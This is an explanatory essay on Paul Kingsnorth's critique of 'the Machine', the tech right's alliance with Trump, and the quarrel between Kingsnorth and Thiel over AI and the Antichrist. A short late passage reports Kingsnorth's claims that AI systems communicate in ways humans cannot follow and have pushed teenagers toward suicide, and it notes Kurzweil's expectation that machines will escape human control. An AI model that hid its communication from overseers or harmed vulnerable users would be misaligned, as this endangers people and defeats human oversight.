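# Paul Kingsnorth on the tech right and Silicon Valley's political alliances

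## Kingsnorth, the Machine and the rise of the tech right

Paul Kingsnorth (born 1972) is an English novelist and essayist who lives on a smallholding in the west of Ireland. He argues that a technological, cultural and political system he calls the Machine has been enclosing human life for at least 300 years. Since publishing *Against the Machine* in September 2025, he has also commented on the tech right, the technology founders and investors who back right-wing parties or causes. In particular, he names Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal.

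Kingsnorth's remarks about the two men are short and come mostly from interviews. His fuller view is spread across the book and a lecture he gave in 2024. He holds that the founders' choice of party makes little difference to the Machine, a position that depends on what he thinks the Machine is.

### From road protests to *Against the Machine*

Kingsnorth studied history at Oxford, where he edited the student newspaper, Cherwell, and joined the protests against road building in 1990s England. Cherwell's *In Conversation with Paul Kingsnorth* mentions that he was arrested for chaining himself to bridges at Twyford Down, a Hampshire hill in the path of a motorway. In the late 1990s he was deputy editor of The Ecologist, an environmental magazine. His first book, *One No, Many Yeses* (2003), is a tour of the centres of resistance to globalisation, from Soweto to Chiapas. In *Occasionally Asked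 Questions*, Kingsnorth says he then saw the same forces flattening local culture at home and wrote *Real England* (2008) about them. His hostility to corporate power therefore began among anti-globalisation protesters, some two decades before Silicon Valley's support for Donald Trump.

In 2009 Kingsnorth and the writer Dougald Hine launched the Dark Mountain Project, a literary movement for people who had stopped believing that campaigns and policy would prevent ecological breakdown. Kingsnorth ran it until 2017. *Dark Ecology*, an essay he wrote during those years, attacks a newer kind of environmentalist who puts faith in biotechnology, nuclear power and markets. He writes that anyone who expects the machine to be "reformed, tamed or defanged" is wasting their time.

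While doing this work, Kingsnorth practised Zen Buddhism for several years and then joined a Wiccan coven. In January 2021 he entered the Romanian Orthodox Church with a baptism in the River Shannon, a baptism he describes in *The Cross and the Machine*. The same year he started a Substack newsletter, The Abbey of Misrule, whose essays became the basis of *Against the Machine*. In *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’* (The New Atlantis, 2026), Charles Carman reads the book as a product of both the conversion and the pandemic, since Kingsnorth thought the official response to Covid had exposed forces already at work in Western societies. His faith also influences what he says about AI.

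### Two senses of the Machine

Kingsnorth told Cherwell that he had needed a whole book because he could not sum up the Machine briefly. He described it as "a kind of technological, cultural, political matrix" that has been building since at least the Industrial Revolution. He said that people cannot live without its digital superstructure, which consumes the natural world to feed itself. He added that it creates "a particular way of seeing", which he called rationalist and left-brained.

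The word thus covers a system and an outlook. As a system, the Machine is concrete. The book describes "an intersection of money power, state power and increasingly coercive and manipulative technologies", in a passage quoted in *After the Machine*, Rhys Laverty's review for Mere Orthodoxy. Kingsnorth's everyday examples are a café where customers have to scan a code to read the menu and a pension that exists only online.

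Kingsnorth also describes the Machine as an outlook, which makes it harder to locate. In an interview with Sayers (2025), *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, he said he prefers to treat modernity itself as a way of seeing, and his book calls the Machine "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance". In Amelink's interview, *Paul Kingsnorth: “AI is not just another technology”*, he says that this outlook, with its attention to efficiency, profit and measurement, comes first. A profit-seeking economy then puts it into practice, and each new generation learns it from birth through electronic networks.

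How one judges the tech right depends on what Kingsnorth means by the Machine. He leans towards treating it as a way of seeing the world, in which case removing Musk and Thiel would change little. He told Sayers that destroying data centres would not be enough, because people who still saw the world in the same way would build more. If the Machine is instead a system of ownership and power, Musk and Thiel matter a great deal, and a government could in principle curb them.

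Kingsnorth credits earlier thinkers with the idea of the Machine. He takes the image of society as a machine chiefly from the American historian Lewis Mumford, whose *The Myth of the Machine* appeared in two volumes between 1967 and 1970. Mumford thought the first such machine was Egypt under the pharaohs, with slaves for its parts, and he compared a pyramid to a space rocket because both use enormous labour to carry a favoured few to heaven. Kingsnorth also draws on a tradition of looking beyond devices that comes from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian. As The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* explains, Ellul used the word "technique" for the whole complex of rationally ordered methods, including machines. The phrase "left-brained" points to the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who argues that the brain's left hemisphere grasps parts and the right grasps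 wholes, and that the modern West has let the left take charge when it ought to serve.

These borrowings fit together less easily than Kingsnorth suggests. Mumford's Egypt predates the Industrial Revolution by thousands of years, but when Sayers pressed Kingsnorth for a starting point, he settled on the "usual suspects", the Enlightenment and the scientific and industrial revolutions. Carman has a more serious complaint. McGilchrist says outright that the left hemisphere's gifts made civilisation possible and that people would be fools to abandon them, whereas Kingsnorth tends to count reason and science among the Machine's features without saying what a proper use of them would be. Carman also finds some of the book's largest claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect", though he thinks something may well be going wrong in the way Kingsnorth describes. But if a drive for ambition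 and control is enough to identify the Machine, it is difficult to say who is not part of it.

### What the Machine displaces

Kingsnorth says that most human cultures rest on four things, which he calls the four Ps: people, place, prayer and the past. He argues that modern life uproots each of them and replaces them with consumerism, ideology and technology. Chalberg (2026), in *Paul Kingsnorth’s “Against the Machine”*, gives the book's replacements as four Ss: science, self, sex and the screen.

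He allows for exceptions. In his Plough essay *Six Ways to Resist the Machine* (2025), he notes that nomads have rich cultures without a permanent tie to one place. He claims that a people can do without one of the four, but that a culture missing two or more has little chance of lasting. He offers this as a rule of thumb, in a format he admits is rather machine-like. The rule lets him judge a technology by whether it leaves people more or less attached to their neighbours, land, faith and history, rather than by whether it works or who profits.

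### The progress trap

Kingsnorth uses the idea of the progress trap, a term he takes from the Canadian writer Ronald Wright, to explain why people don't give up the Machine despite the damage he sees it doing. Wright defines it in *Ronald Wright: Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?* (2019) as "a chain of successes which, upon reaching a certain scale, leads to disaster". Stone Age hunters became so good at killing game that they ran out of it. The Sumerians, in what is now Iraq, irrigated their fields until salt ruined them.

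Kingsnorth puts the weight on what happens next. A new technology makes life easier but brings side effects, people reach for further technology to deal with the side effects, and each round leaves them more dependent than before. His example in the Cherwell interview is farming since the Second World War:

1. Nitrogen fertilisers and pesticides produced far larger harvests.
2. With more food, the population grew.
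3. The same methods depleted the soil and killed insects on a vast scale.
4. By then there were millions more people to feed, so farmers could not return to the older, less intensive methods.
5. That left new forms of intensive technology as the only remedy, with side effects of their own to come.

He had told much the same story years earlier in *Dark Ecology*, where genetically modified crops are the latest remedy. He granted that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and farm chemicals between the 1940s and the 1970s, may have fed a billion people who would otherwise have starved. He also bet that in forty years someone would call the next invention, perhaps vat-grown meat, a moral necessity on the same grounds.

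The fourth step is the strongest part of the argument, and the philosopher John Gray, one of Kingsnorth's sharper critics, accepts it. In *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, Gray (2025) points out that most of the world's eight billion people would probably die without mechanised agriculture, shipping and refrigeration. Unlike Kingsnorth, he concludes that if there is no way back, nuclear energy and high-tech food production are the best ways to shrink humanity's footprint and return land to the wild, and that renouncing them would destroy what is left of the nature Kingsnorth wants to save. The farming example cannot settle this disagreement, because it shows that a society may be unable to give up a technology, but not that every later remedy must make things worse. Wright still hopes for political reform, and thinks that the wealth already taken from nature might pay for a lasting future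 if people shared and managed it.

Kingsnorth calls AI a perfect case of the trap, and expects it to cause mass unemployment and a "reality collapse" in which nobody can tell what is real. AI fits the pattern less well than fertiliser, which met an obvious need. Kingsnorth asks of AI, "What's the problem it's trying to solve?" and says that nobody seems to know, though at least one member of the tech right has given an answer.

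### Silicon Valley's turn to Trump

Thiel was an early figure in the tech right. In July 2016 he spoke at the Republican National Convention, where he said he was proud to be gay and proud to be a Republican. According to Third Bit's *Technofascism* (2026), a blog essay, he had already spent years funding Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants an unelected chief executive to govern the United States. That December Thiel brought Trump together with the heads of the large technology companies. Walker (2026) writes that little came of the meeting in *The shifting politics of Big Tech*, a review of the journalist Jacob Silverman's 2025 book *Gilded Rage*. Most of the chief executives leaned Democratic, and Trump talked of breaking up their monopolies. Thiel went on supporting Republican politicians, including his protégé JD Vance, whose 2022 Senate campaign in Ohio he helped fund.

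The wider shift came after the pandemic. Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and by 2024 was posting an average of 60 times a day, by The New Republic's count. On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally, and Musk endorsed him the same day. Two days later Trump picked Vance, who had once compared him to Hitler, as his running mate. Other PayPal veterans such as David Sacks backed the ticket, the cryptocurrency industry contributed large sums, and X became a platform for the campaign.

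At Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, Musk sat near the president's family, along with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google. Musk then led the Department of Government Efficiency, a drive to cut federal spending and staff. He left at the end of May, and within days he and Trump were publicly attacking each other over a budget bill. Walker says their friendship lasted six months and finds the coalition incoherent from the start. Musk's companies had grown on electric-car subsidies and NASA contracts, but he had allied himself with a president who opposed electric cars and wanted to cut public spending.

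Accounts from 2026 differ on how much of the alliance is left. In January, McGillis's *How liberals lost tech* (2026) quoted the technology writer Jasmine Sun, who had noticed "a sense of embarrassment and a sense of retreat" among the investors who had hoped for deregulation. Walker, writing in February, thought Trump still favoured the industry, above all AI and cryptocurrency, even though his economic policies often conflicted with its interests. In May, Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) still treated Musk, Thiel and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as leading Silicon Valley funders of the New Right. The quarrel between Musk and Trump had not ended the wider alliance.

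### The founders' reasons

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had grievances against the Biden administration, and Andreessen complained in particular about its approach to regulating AI. McGillis places them among the investors who thought the Democrats had abandoned free markets and gone too far with antitrust enforcement. Musk talked more about culture. He said he had bought Twitter to protect free speech and railed against what he called the "woke mind virus".

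Silverman, who is on the left, is sceptical of much of this. According to Walker, he attributes the shift largely to the resentment of very rich men who had come to feel like outsiders and thought they deserved political power to match their wealth. Silverman told the economist Paul Krugman, in Krugman's *Gilded Rage: Talking With Jacob Silverman*, that some of them are serious about anti-democratic ideas. Walker admires the book but fairly asks why anyone should have expected Silicon Valley to be liberal. He recalls that in 2018 several Google employees sued the company for bias against people with conservative views.

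Thiel's explanation is the most developed, and it barely involves deregulation. He gave it in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, an interview that New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes at length. He said that ships, railways, cars and planes kept getting faster from 1750 to 1970, up to Concorde and the Apollo missions, and that progress then slowed almost everywhere outside computing. He blamed a shortage of ideas and risk-averse institutions, but also "very legitimate worries" about environmental and nuclear catastrophe. He defines the middle class as people who expect their children to do better than they did, and he fears that society unravels once they lose that expectation.

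Thiel called Silicon Valley's support for Trump "deeply linked to the stagnation issue". He said executives such as Zuckerberg had been liberal by default, and when liberalism didn't work they tried more of it, until they gave up. Thiel admitted he was speaking for other people, and his account makes him look farsighted. There is better evidence about Thiel himself. McGillis cites an email from January 2020, a year before Biden took office, in which Thiel was already writing of a "broken generational compact" between the old and the young.

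Thiel wants to recover the acceleration that began around 1750, which Kingsnorth regards as the growth of the Machine. They agree on part of the mechanism, since Thiel's remark that "all of our institutions are predicated on growth" is close to what Kingsnorth means by a trap. Thiel's way out is more technology. He told Douthat that AI was roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, perhaps too small to end the stagnation. He would rather have Mars and a cure for dementia as well, but said, "If all we have is A.I., I will take it."

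## The claim that left and right both serve the Machine

Thiel backs the right because he hopes it will restart technological growth. Kingsnorth, who wants that growth to stop, thinks the choice of party matters very little. "The Machine rolls on, and it absorbs the left, and it absorbs the right," he told Cherwell. He added that Thiel and Musk still run the world, and said, "I don't really care whether they're conservative or liberal." The interview is undated, but he probably gave it between September 2025, when his book came out, and June 2026. Musk had fallen out with Trump by then.

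Kingsnorth makes the case for this view in pieces, across a 2022 essay, the book and several interviews. The sequence below is a reconstruction, and he does not set the argument out this way himself:

1. The way to judge a political side is to ask whether it limits the Machine.
2. The cultural left breaks down inherited customs, and corporations sell people the replacements.
3. The right's defenders of the West mostly end up defending capitalism, which also breaks customs down.
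4. The culture war between the two, which social media intensifies, takes up people's attention while the owners of technology gain money and power.
5. Neither side therefore limits the Machine, and it makes no difference which of them Musk and Thiel support.

Kingsnorth assumes the opening premise more than he argues for it. He told Cherwell that his politics is one of "scale and place and roots", and that he agrees with much on both the left and the right. Someone who cares most about wages, abortion or deportations would apply a different test and find large differences between the parties. Kingsnorth doesn't deny that such things matter, and he told Sayers that people have to stand up against what is wrong or evil. His remark about Musk and Thiel is easier to defend if he meant only that their party makes no difference to where technology is heading.

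### The pincer

Kingsnorth's case against the left is the oldest part of his argument. In an essay for the website UnHerd, Kingsnorth (2022) compares the left and corporate capitalism to the two arms of a pincer. One arm takes apart a people's history, national identity and sexual norms, and "the other moves in to monetise the resulting fragments". He thinks the two fit together because both are utopian, distrust the past, dislike borders and reject the limits that religion or nature would place on the individual. A global market also needs global tastes, so a company selling burgers in Asia gains when people there care less about their own food.

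Kingsnorth supports this claim by quoting the Canadian conservative philosopher George Grant, who said that the directors of General Motors and the followers of the radical philosopher Herbert Marcuse "sail down the same river in different boats". He also asks what kind of revolution Nike would sponsor and YouTube would police. His answer draws on the academic Eric Kaufmann, who calls a set of progressive beliefs about culture "Left-modernism". Kingsnorth says these beliefs now belong to the professional and managerial class, roughly the top tenth of society, which has gained most from globalisation.

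The evidence does not fully support the claim. A company that adopts a progressive slogan may simply be following its customers or staff, and the slogan is evidence only that business and progressive politics can coexist. The claim also leaves out the left that built trade unions and welfare states, both of which restrained markets. Kingsnorth partly concedes this in the same essay, where he says that the left has traditionally been correct about the harm global capitalism does.

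Another difficulty is that the pincer passage was in print by July 2022, two years before Musk endorsed Trump, and the version Gray quotes from the book differs by only a few words. Kingsnorth was less even-handed in 2022 than he later became. He wrote then that the sharpest critics of corporate globalisation were now often on the right, and he told UnHerd (2023) that the left had "colonised" environmentalism. After that, some of the richest men in technology publicly turned against progressives.

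One could take their move as confirmation, since it suggests that capital will work with whichever movement is useful. The historian Quinn Slobodian gives good evidence for this in Byline Times' *How Elon Musk and the Tech Billionaires Hijacked the State* (2026). He says that Musk's SpaceX, founded in 2002, existed largely because of military demand during the War on Terror. Under Barack Obama, Musk presented Tesla as the future of green motoring and secured a government loan of nearly $500 million, which Slobodian thinks saved it from bankruptcy. Slobodian argues that American governments since Bill Clinton's have let Silicon Valley decide the direction of the economy.

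But the 2022 essay made a stronger claim, that progressive leftism and corporate capitalism were "variants of the same modern ideal". If they were, leading capitalists would hardly have dropped progressives so quickly. The split may have begun before Kingsnorth wrote the essay. Silverman told Krugman that the industry did fine under Biden and that its turn to the right had started earlier. He became interested in the subject when David Sacks got involved in California politics around 2021 and 2022.

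Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor, argues in *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), an interview on the podcast Straight White American Jesus, that a small class of billionaires radicalised while the wider technology world did not. He says they were reacting to social pressure after the pandemic and to the MeToo movement. If Daub is right, much of the progressive culture in technology companies belonged to employees and managers, and several owners resented it. Kingsnorth had also placed that culture in the managerial class, but he treated managers and the owners of capital as one force.

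The idea that capital has no fixed ally therefore holds up, but not the idea that it shares a root with the left. Kingsnorth could reply that the tech right breaks down customs without progressive help. *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell, describes one faction of the American right as dreaming of "a radical acceleration of the forces of change", regardless of the effect on society. The reply is fair, but it makes the left much less important to the process than the pincer passage suggests.

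### Defenders of the West

Kingsnorth says less about the right. He told Sayers that he first reacted to the culture war by wanting to join the team fighting the "mad woke Left". He then decided that this was a trap and that he would rather live in a forest or a monastery. Finally he came to see why radicals want to pull the West apart, because he thinks the modern West has largely become the Machine. The West's defenders, he said, often end up defending "a kind of capitalism", a statist Christianity or a 1950s conservatism that they probably wouldn't want to live under.

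He named no conservative who fits this description, and his 2022 essay mentions some who do not. These are traditionalists and "post-liberals" who attack globalisation for harming families, working-class prospects and local communities. So the premise describes what the right often does, but the conclusion follows only if the right does it whenever it has power. Trump's second term tests this, because his coalition contains both kinds of conservative.

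### Where the right divided

Farrell thinks progress towards one faction's goal sets back the other's, because one wants a stable culture in which everyone shares the same values and the other wants permanent disruption. *Muskian Futurism* (Ranger and Ranger, 2025) likewise treats the ideas around Musk as distinct from nationalism, and as running parallel to other groups with similar influence over the administration. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a leading voice of the populist right, speaks of "huge, almost unbridgeable differences" in New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*.

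The factions fought over skilled immigration before Trump took office. In December 2024, Musk defended the H-1B visa, which lets American companies hire skilled workers from abroad, while Bannon and other populists attacked it. Trump took Musk's side. In September 2025, after Musk had left government, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications.

Tariffs divided them again in 2025. New Lines Magazine describes Peter Navarro, the adviser behind Trump's protectionism, as a longtime ally of Bannon. Musk called Navarro a "moron" and "dumber than a sack of bricks", and Trump went ahead with the tariffs.

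The third dispute was about AI. Many technology investors wanted Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, and Republicans put this ban in Trump's budget bill. Bannon and several Republican governors campaigned against it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump pursued the same aim by executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

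These episodes show that the technology owners do not always get their way, and that their choice of allies has consequences for them. They are less clear evidence against Kingsnorth. A visa fee changes who writes software and a tariff changes where factories are built, but neither makes anyone less dependent on machines. The AI vote is harder for him to explain, because almost every senator in both parties voted to leave states free to restrict AI, which he regards as the Machine's latest product. He could point out that the president then attacked those state laws by another route. Even so, politicians on both sides had refused the industry something it badly wanted, which they would have had no reason to do if they merely served the Machine.

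### The culture war as a distraction

"We have a culture war because we don't have a culture," Kingsnorth told Cherwell. He means that people who have lost a local culture and a shared faith look for belonging in a political tribe. Social media then feeds them more and more extreme material, from the right or from the left, and they come to hate the other tribe. Meanwhile, he says, the money goes to Musk and Thiel, and nobody gets closer to solving the problems.

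Kingsnorth even says that there would be no culture war without social media, although the underlying disagreements would remain. This is too strong, since Patrick Buchanan told the Republican convention in 1992 that a cultural war was under way, more than a decade before Facebook existed. More plausibly, the platforms make such quarrels constant and profit from them.

Musk and Thiel are awkward examples of Kingsnorth's claim that the owners profit while the public fights. Thiel invested early in Facebook, but Palantir, the data-analysis company he co-founded, earns its money from governments and corporations and does not depend on angry users. Musk owns a platform, but he seems to have joined the fight himself. According to Democracy for Sale's *It's Elon Musk's world*, X has radicalised its owner, who replies to and spreads ever more extreme far-right posts.

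Musk and Thiel also spend money as if political outcomes mattered. Barrett (2026), in *Thinking About the ‘Tech Fascists’ and What to Do About Them*, reports that Musk spent at least $291 million on Trump and other Republicans in 2024, more than any other Republican donor. In September 2026, Barrett reported that Musk was likely to spend another $100 million on the midterm elections. Thiel has given millions to causes that include defeating a proposed California tax on billionaires.

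Kingsnorth might answer that they are buying better terms within a system that would carry on under either party. But he also complains that the money goes to Musk and Thiel, and a tax on billionaires would take some of it back, so it matters who wins for that complaint at least.

### Rival accounts of the tech right

Two books published in 2026, both from the left, treat the alliance between technology and the right as a central fact of current politics. In *Muskism*, Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff compare Musk to Henry Ford. As Barrett summarises it, Ford offered rising wages and a car in every garage, while Musk offers states and individuals a way to protect themselves in an unstable world by connecting to his infrastructure. NASA and the Pentagon come to rely on SpaceX, and soldiers on its Starlink satellites. Slobodian and Tarnoff call this "sovereignty-as-a-service",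 meaning that a government rents from a company the powers that make it independent.

This resembles Kingsnorth's progress trap, because each convenience leaves the user more dependent. But in *Muskism* the user depends on a particular owner under a contract. A government could in principle sign with someone else or build its own rockets, and the owner uses his power according to his politics. Slobodian told Democracy for Sale that Musk moved to the far right partly because he came to believe in a "white genocide", and partly because he was "looking for the Tesla of politics", outsider parties that could overtake the established ones. Neither reason has much to do with efficiency or profit in the ordinary sense, and anyone who did not care whether Musk was conservative or liberal would miss both.

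Jacobin's *Elon Musk Represents the Right’s New Reactionary Modernism* (2026), a socialist review of the book, says the book dwells on ideology and obscures the wider political and economic forces that let Musk flourish. This criticism partly matches Kingsnorth's approach, since he would also look beyond Musk himself. It is a little unfair to Slobodian, whose history of loans and military contracts is about those forces.

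In *End Times Fascism*, Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor describe an alliance of religious believers in the end times, accelerationist technologists, and ethnic nationalists. All three groups expect catastrophe and do not try to prevent it. McManus (2026), in *Boom, Boom, Boom…A Review of Klein and Taylor’s End Times Fascism*, quotes their view that the movement no longer offers an end to the turmoil, only a belief in some form of "bunkered survivalism". He admires the book but warns that "fascism" is among the most overused and disputed words in any language.

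In Taylor and desikan's *Astra Taylor on Big Tech, Fascism and Reclaiming Democratic Power* (2026), Taylor says that understanding why technologists sided with Trump requires looking at the expected profits from AI, which she links to capitalism's premise that growth must never end. Kingsnorth could agree with nearly all of this, but the two differ over what follows from it. Taylor thinks that corporations were the junior partner in the fascism of the 1920s and 1930s, whereas today's are large enough to extract contracts and legal protection from the state. She also thinks that voters and organisers can beat this coalition, but Kingsnorth expects the same technology to arrive even if they do.

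The English novelist Will Self takes a position closer to Kingsnorth's and explains the mechanism more clearly. In *The Machine No Longer Needs a Master*, Self (2026) accepts that Klein and Taylor's groups have converged but objects that "convergence is not cohesion, still less command". He describes a loop that needs no overall plan or shared philosophy, because each party reacts to the others. AI companies demand energy because their competitors do, and states subsidise them for fear of falling behind. Fossil-fuel companies meet the demand, the climate worsens and more people migrate. Nationalists win votes by opposing the migrants and build up border surveillance, which requires more computing and so more energy.

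If Self is right, competition makes the politics of any one participant matter little. Kingsnorth instead attributes this to a shared way of seeing, which is much harder to observe. Gray gives a historical case that supports competition as the explanation. Kingsnorth devotes a chapter of his book to the American warships that arrived in 1853 to open Japan to trade. Gray adds that Japan then industrialised so fast that it destroyed a Russian fleet in 1905, while Tibet, which had chosen to stand apart from the modern world, fell to a Chinese invasion in 1950. A government that fears Tibet's fate will build the machines whatever its leaders think of modernity.

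Self's reply still overstates Taylor's argument. She calls the far right "fractious" and full of disagreements, so her argument doesn't depend on the unified command that he says is missing. People also choose some of the links in his loop. Data centres don't force politicians to respond to migration with more surveillance, and Musk didn't have to spend $291 million supporting one side.

### How broad is the Machine?

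Carman's complaint in The New Atlantis that the concept is too broad is strongest here. He points out that the book describes the Machine as a new god, a sovereign power disguised as "mere 'economy'" and "the liberal anticulture made manifest". It also treats cities as a sign of the Machine, and Augustine and Aquinas as contributors to it. In *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, a review for Philosophy Now, Repp notes that the book discusses cars, smartphones and lawnmowers as much as AI, and concludes that the Machine is another name for modernity.

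If the Machine is modernity itself, as Repp reads it, the claim that left and right both serve it is true but nearly empty. Every modern party is part of modernity, so nothing that happened in 2024 could have made a difference. If the Machine is only the system of money, state power and technology, the claim has real content and could be false. It would be harder to defend if a governing party gave up a profitable technology to protect a place or a way of life, and its successors kept to the decision. It would also be harder to defend if one side, over many years and in many countries, consistently did more than the other to restrain digital identity schemes or AI, two of the things that worry Kingsnorth most. He has not said whether he would accept either test.

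Carman partly defends the vagueness. He compares the Machine to slow poisoning, where the victim can mistake each symptom for something else and proof comes too late to help. The comparison is a reason to take Kingsnorth's warning seriously before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't help determine whether one party serves the Machine less than the other.

Kingsnorth once credited a politician, Donald Trump, with making a difference. His first book opened with the Zapatistas, the indigenous rebels in southern Mexico who rose up in 1994 on the day NAFTA, the North American free trade agreement, came into force. In 2022 he pointed out to the left that Trump, a Republican, had ended the treaty, which neither the Zapatistas nor any socialist government had done. He also wrote that Trump was right to see globalisation as a con that empowered capital at the expense of nations. But the agreement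 that replaced NAFTA in 2020 kept most trade between the three countries free of tariffs, which rather supports the gloomier view Kingsnorth gave Cherwell.

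## AI as a religious project, and the quarrel with Thiel over the Antichrist

Kingsnorth cares a great deal about what technologists are trying to build, but not about which party Musk and Thiel support. By that standard, a progressive who set out to make a superhuman mind would be as dangerous as a conservative who did. He had this worry before Silicon Valley turned to Trump. In June 2023, he brought up Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who works at Google, when he talked to UnHerd about people who had knowingly created an addictive system.

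### The argument from "Not yet"

In the September 2025 interview with Sayers, Kingsnorth said that the people in Silicon Valley pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans at most or all mental tasks, "all talk like prophets or priests or religious philosophers". His example was Kurzweil, who wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists. Kurzweil expects a "singularity", when machines overtake human intelligence and get out of human control.

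Kingsnorth also told a story about the journalist Ezra Klein, who had asked AI developers why they were building something they thought might destroy the world. As Kingsnorth tells it, their only answer was that they more or less felt responsible for ushering a new being into the world. He compared this to Genesis, where Adam and Eve eat the forbidden fruit to become like gods. "We're trying to create God," he said. He concluded that since the builders talk about AI in spiritual terms, everyone else should see it that way too.

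Kingsnorth was open about how much of this is a hunch. When Sayers asked whether an external force was at work, he said that as a Christian he believes in external forces of evil, but that this was "an intuition" and he wasn't trying to prove anything. He also warned that it is easy to predict the Antichrist "every five minutes". Sayers reminded him that his book names the Antichrist and describes the machines as a body whose mind is still developing. "I'll stand by that," Kingsnorth said, but he added that he didn't know whether the mind was the Antichrist, a man or something demonic, and wasn't sure humans could create a mind at all.

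He therefore asserts that the builders are trying to make a god and that their machines are more than machines, but he has only an intuition about what else the machines might be. Evidence of the builders' motives can bear on the first claim, but it is much harder to say what evidence would bear on the second.

### From the builders' talk to the machines

Some builders do talk this way. Musk told an audience at MIT in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and the next year he helped to found OpenAI. But Klein's account was more careful than Kingsnorth's summary of it. In his New York Times column of March 2023, Klein wrote that people gave him different answers, and that many, though not all, felt the responsibility Kingsnorth describes. "All" is certainly wrong, since thousands of people in the industry work on search results and spam filters.

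Musk's remark also shows how little such language proves. He was warning of a danger, and a person can talk of demons without believing in them. Religious beliefs may explain why someone makes something without revealing what it is. Isaac Newton wrote at length on the prophecies of Daniel and Revelation, but hardly anyone considers the theory of gravity a religious project.

Kingsnorth would not be reassured if AI's builders stopped using religious language. He told Sayers that belief in progress is a new theology, so a developer who spoke only of efficiency and quarterly earnings would still be serving it unknowingly. His case therefore depends less on what the builders say than he suggests.

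The argument is more persuasive as an explanation of why warnings don't stop the work. Someone who feels called to bring a new being into the world is unlikely to stop because it may destroy jobs or even kill people. But competition, which Will Self sees as driving the growth of AI, would produce the same behaviour. A company that believes the technology is dangerous might still build it because it expects a rival to handle it worse.

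Kingsnorth told Sayers he saw other signs that something sinister is going on. He said that nobody really knows how these systems work, that they talk to each other in ways people can't understand, and that they are persuading teenagers to kill themselves. Researchers do have a poor understanding of AI's inner workings, and bereaved families have accused AI companies in court of contributing to suicides. These are serious matters, but haste and negligence could explain them without any darker force.

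Kingsnorth returned to the subject with Douthat in November 2025, in the podcast episode *This Is the War Against Human Nature*, which has a segment titled "Thiel, Musk, and The Antichrist". He told Douthat that "there's something very spiritually dark about the internet". Douthat had interviewed Thiel five months earlier, and Thiel had used the figure of the Antichrist to describe people who resist technology.

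### Thiel's reasoning

In Christian tradition the Antichrist is the final deceiver and enemy of Christ. Thiel explained his interest in October 2024 to Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. He began with a gap in two old works of fiction, a short tale by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and *Lord of the World* by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man comes to rule the world, but the authors hardly explain how, beyond some hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks that events since 1945 supply the missing steps:

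1. Nuclear weapons, and later the prospect of engineered pandemics and dangerous AI, gave people good reason to fear the end of the world.
2. Dangers on that scale seem to require a world government. A 1946 film about the atomic bomb put the choice as "one world or none".
3. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, such a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
4. People would normally refuse this, but if they were frightened enough they would accept it.
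5. The Antichrist would therefore come to power "by talking about Armageddon all the time", and would promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

Thiel objects to a world government whoever runs it. Nothing outside it could check its power and nobody could leave, which he compared to "East Germany with no escape". According to the Hoover Institution, he argued in the first half of the conversation that AI and nuclear weapons have apocalyptic potential. But he thinks stopping such technologies is more dangerous still, because people in an economy that doesn't grow fight over a fixed amount of wealth and drift towards dictatorship. He prefers "Antichrist or Armageddon" to "one world or none" because both options sound bad, which pushes people to look for a third.

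Thiel and Sam Wolfe traced the idea through literature in "Voyages to the End of the World", an essay published in *First Things* in November 2025. They start with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), about a hidden island whose scientists seek "the effecting of all things possible". They read one of its characters as an Antichrist who would conquer the world through science. In the comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), by contrast, a billionaire fakes an alien attack so that the frightened superpowers will accept a world government. Thiel and Wolfe think the atomic bomb explains the change, because once science could end the world, a tyrant could gain more by frightening people about the future than by promising them inventions.

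Thiel named living people in his lectures. In leaked recordings of four talks he gave in San Francisco in September 2025, quoted in Fortune (2026), he called the modern Antichrist a "Luddite who wants to stop all science" and said, "It's someone like Greta," meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg. He paired her with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who believes superintelligence would kill everyone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel regards such people as "legionnaires" who help the Antichrist without knowing it. Lichtenberg adds that Thiel has reportedly extended the charge to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI.

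Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026. According to Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), he had expected the Church to ignore him, but a crowd of photographers turned up. The National Catholic Reporter says the Catholic universities first linked to the event later denied any official part in it. It also reports that Vice President JD Vance credits Thiel in a 2026 memoir as a major influence on his path into the Catholic Church.

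### Is the theory too convenient?

Lichtenberg's main objection is that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir does best with little oversight of surveillance, and the AI companies close to him benefit from loose rules. But a belief that suits someone's investments may still be true. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) treats the lectures as a surprisingly libertarian warning about government overreach. People without such investments have also long distrusted concentrated power, and governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed.

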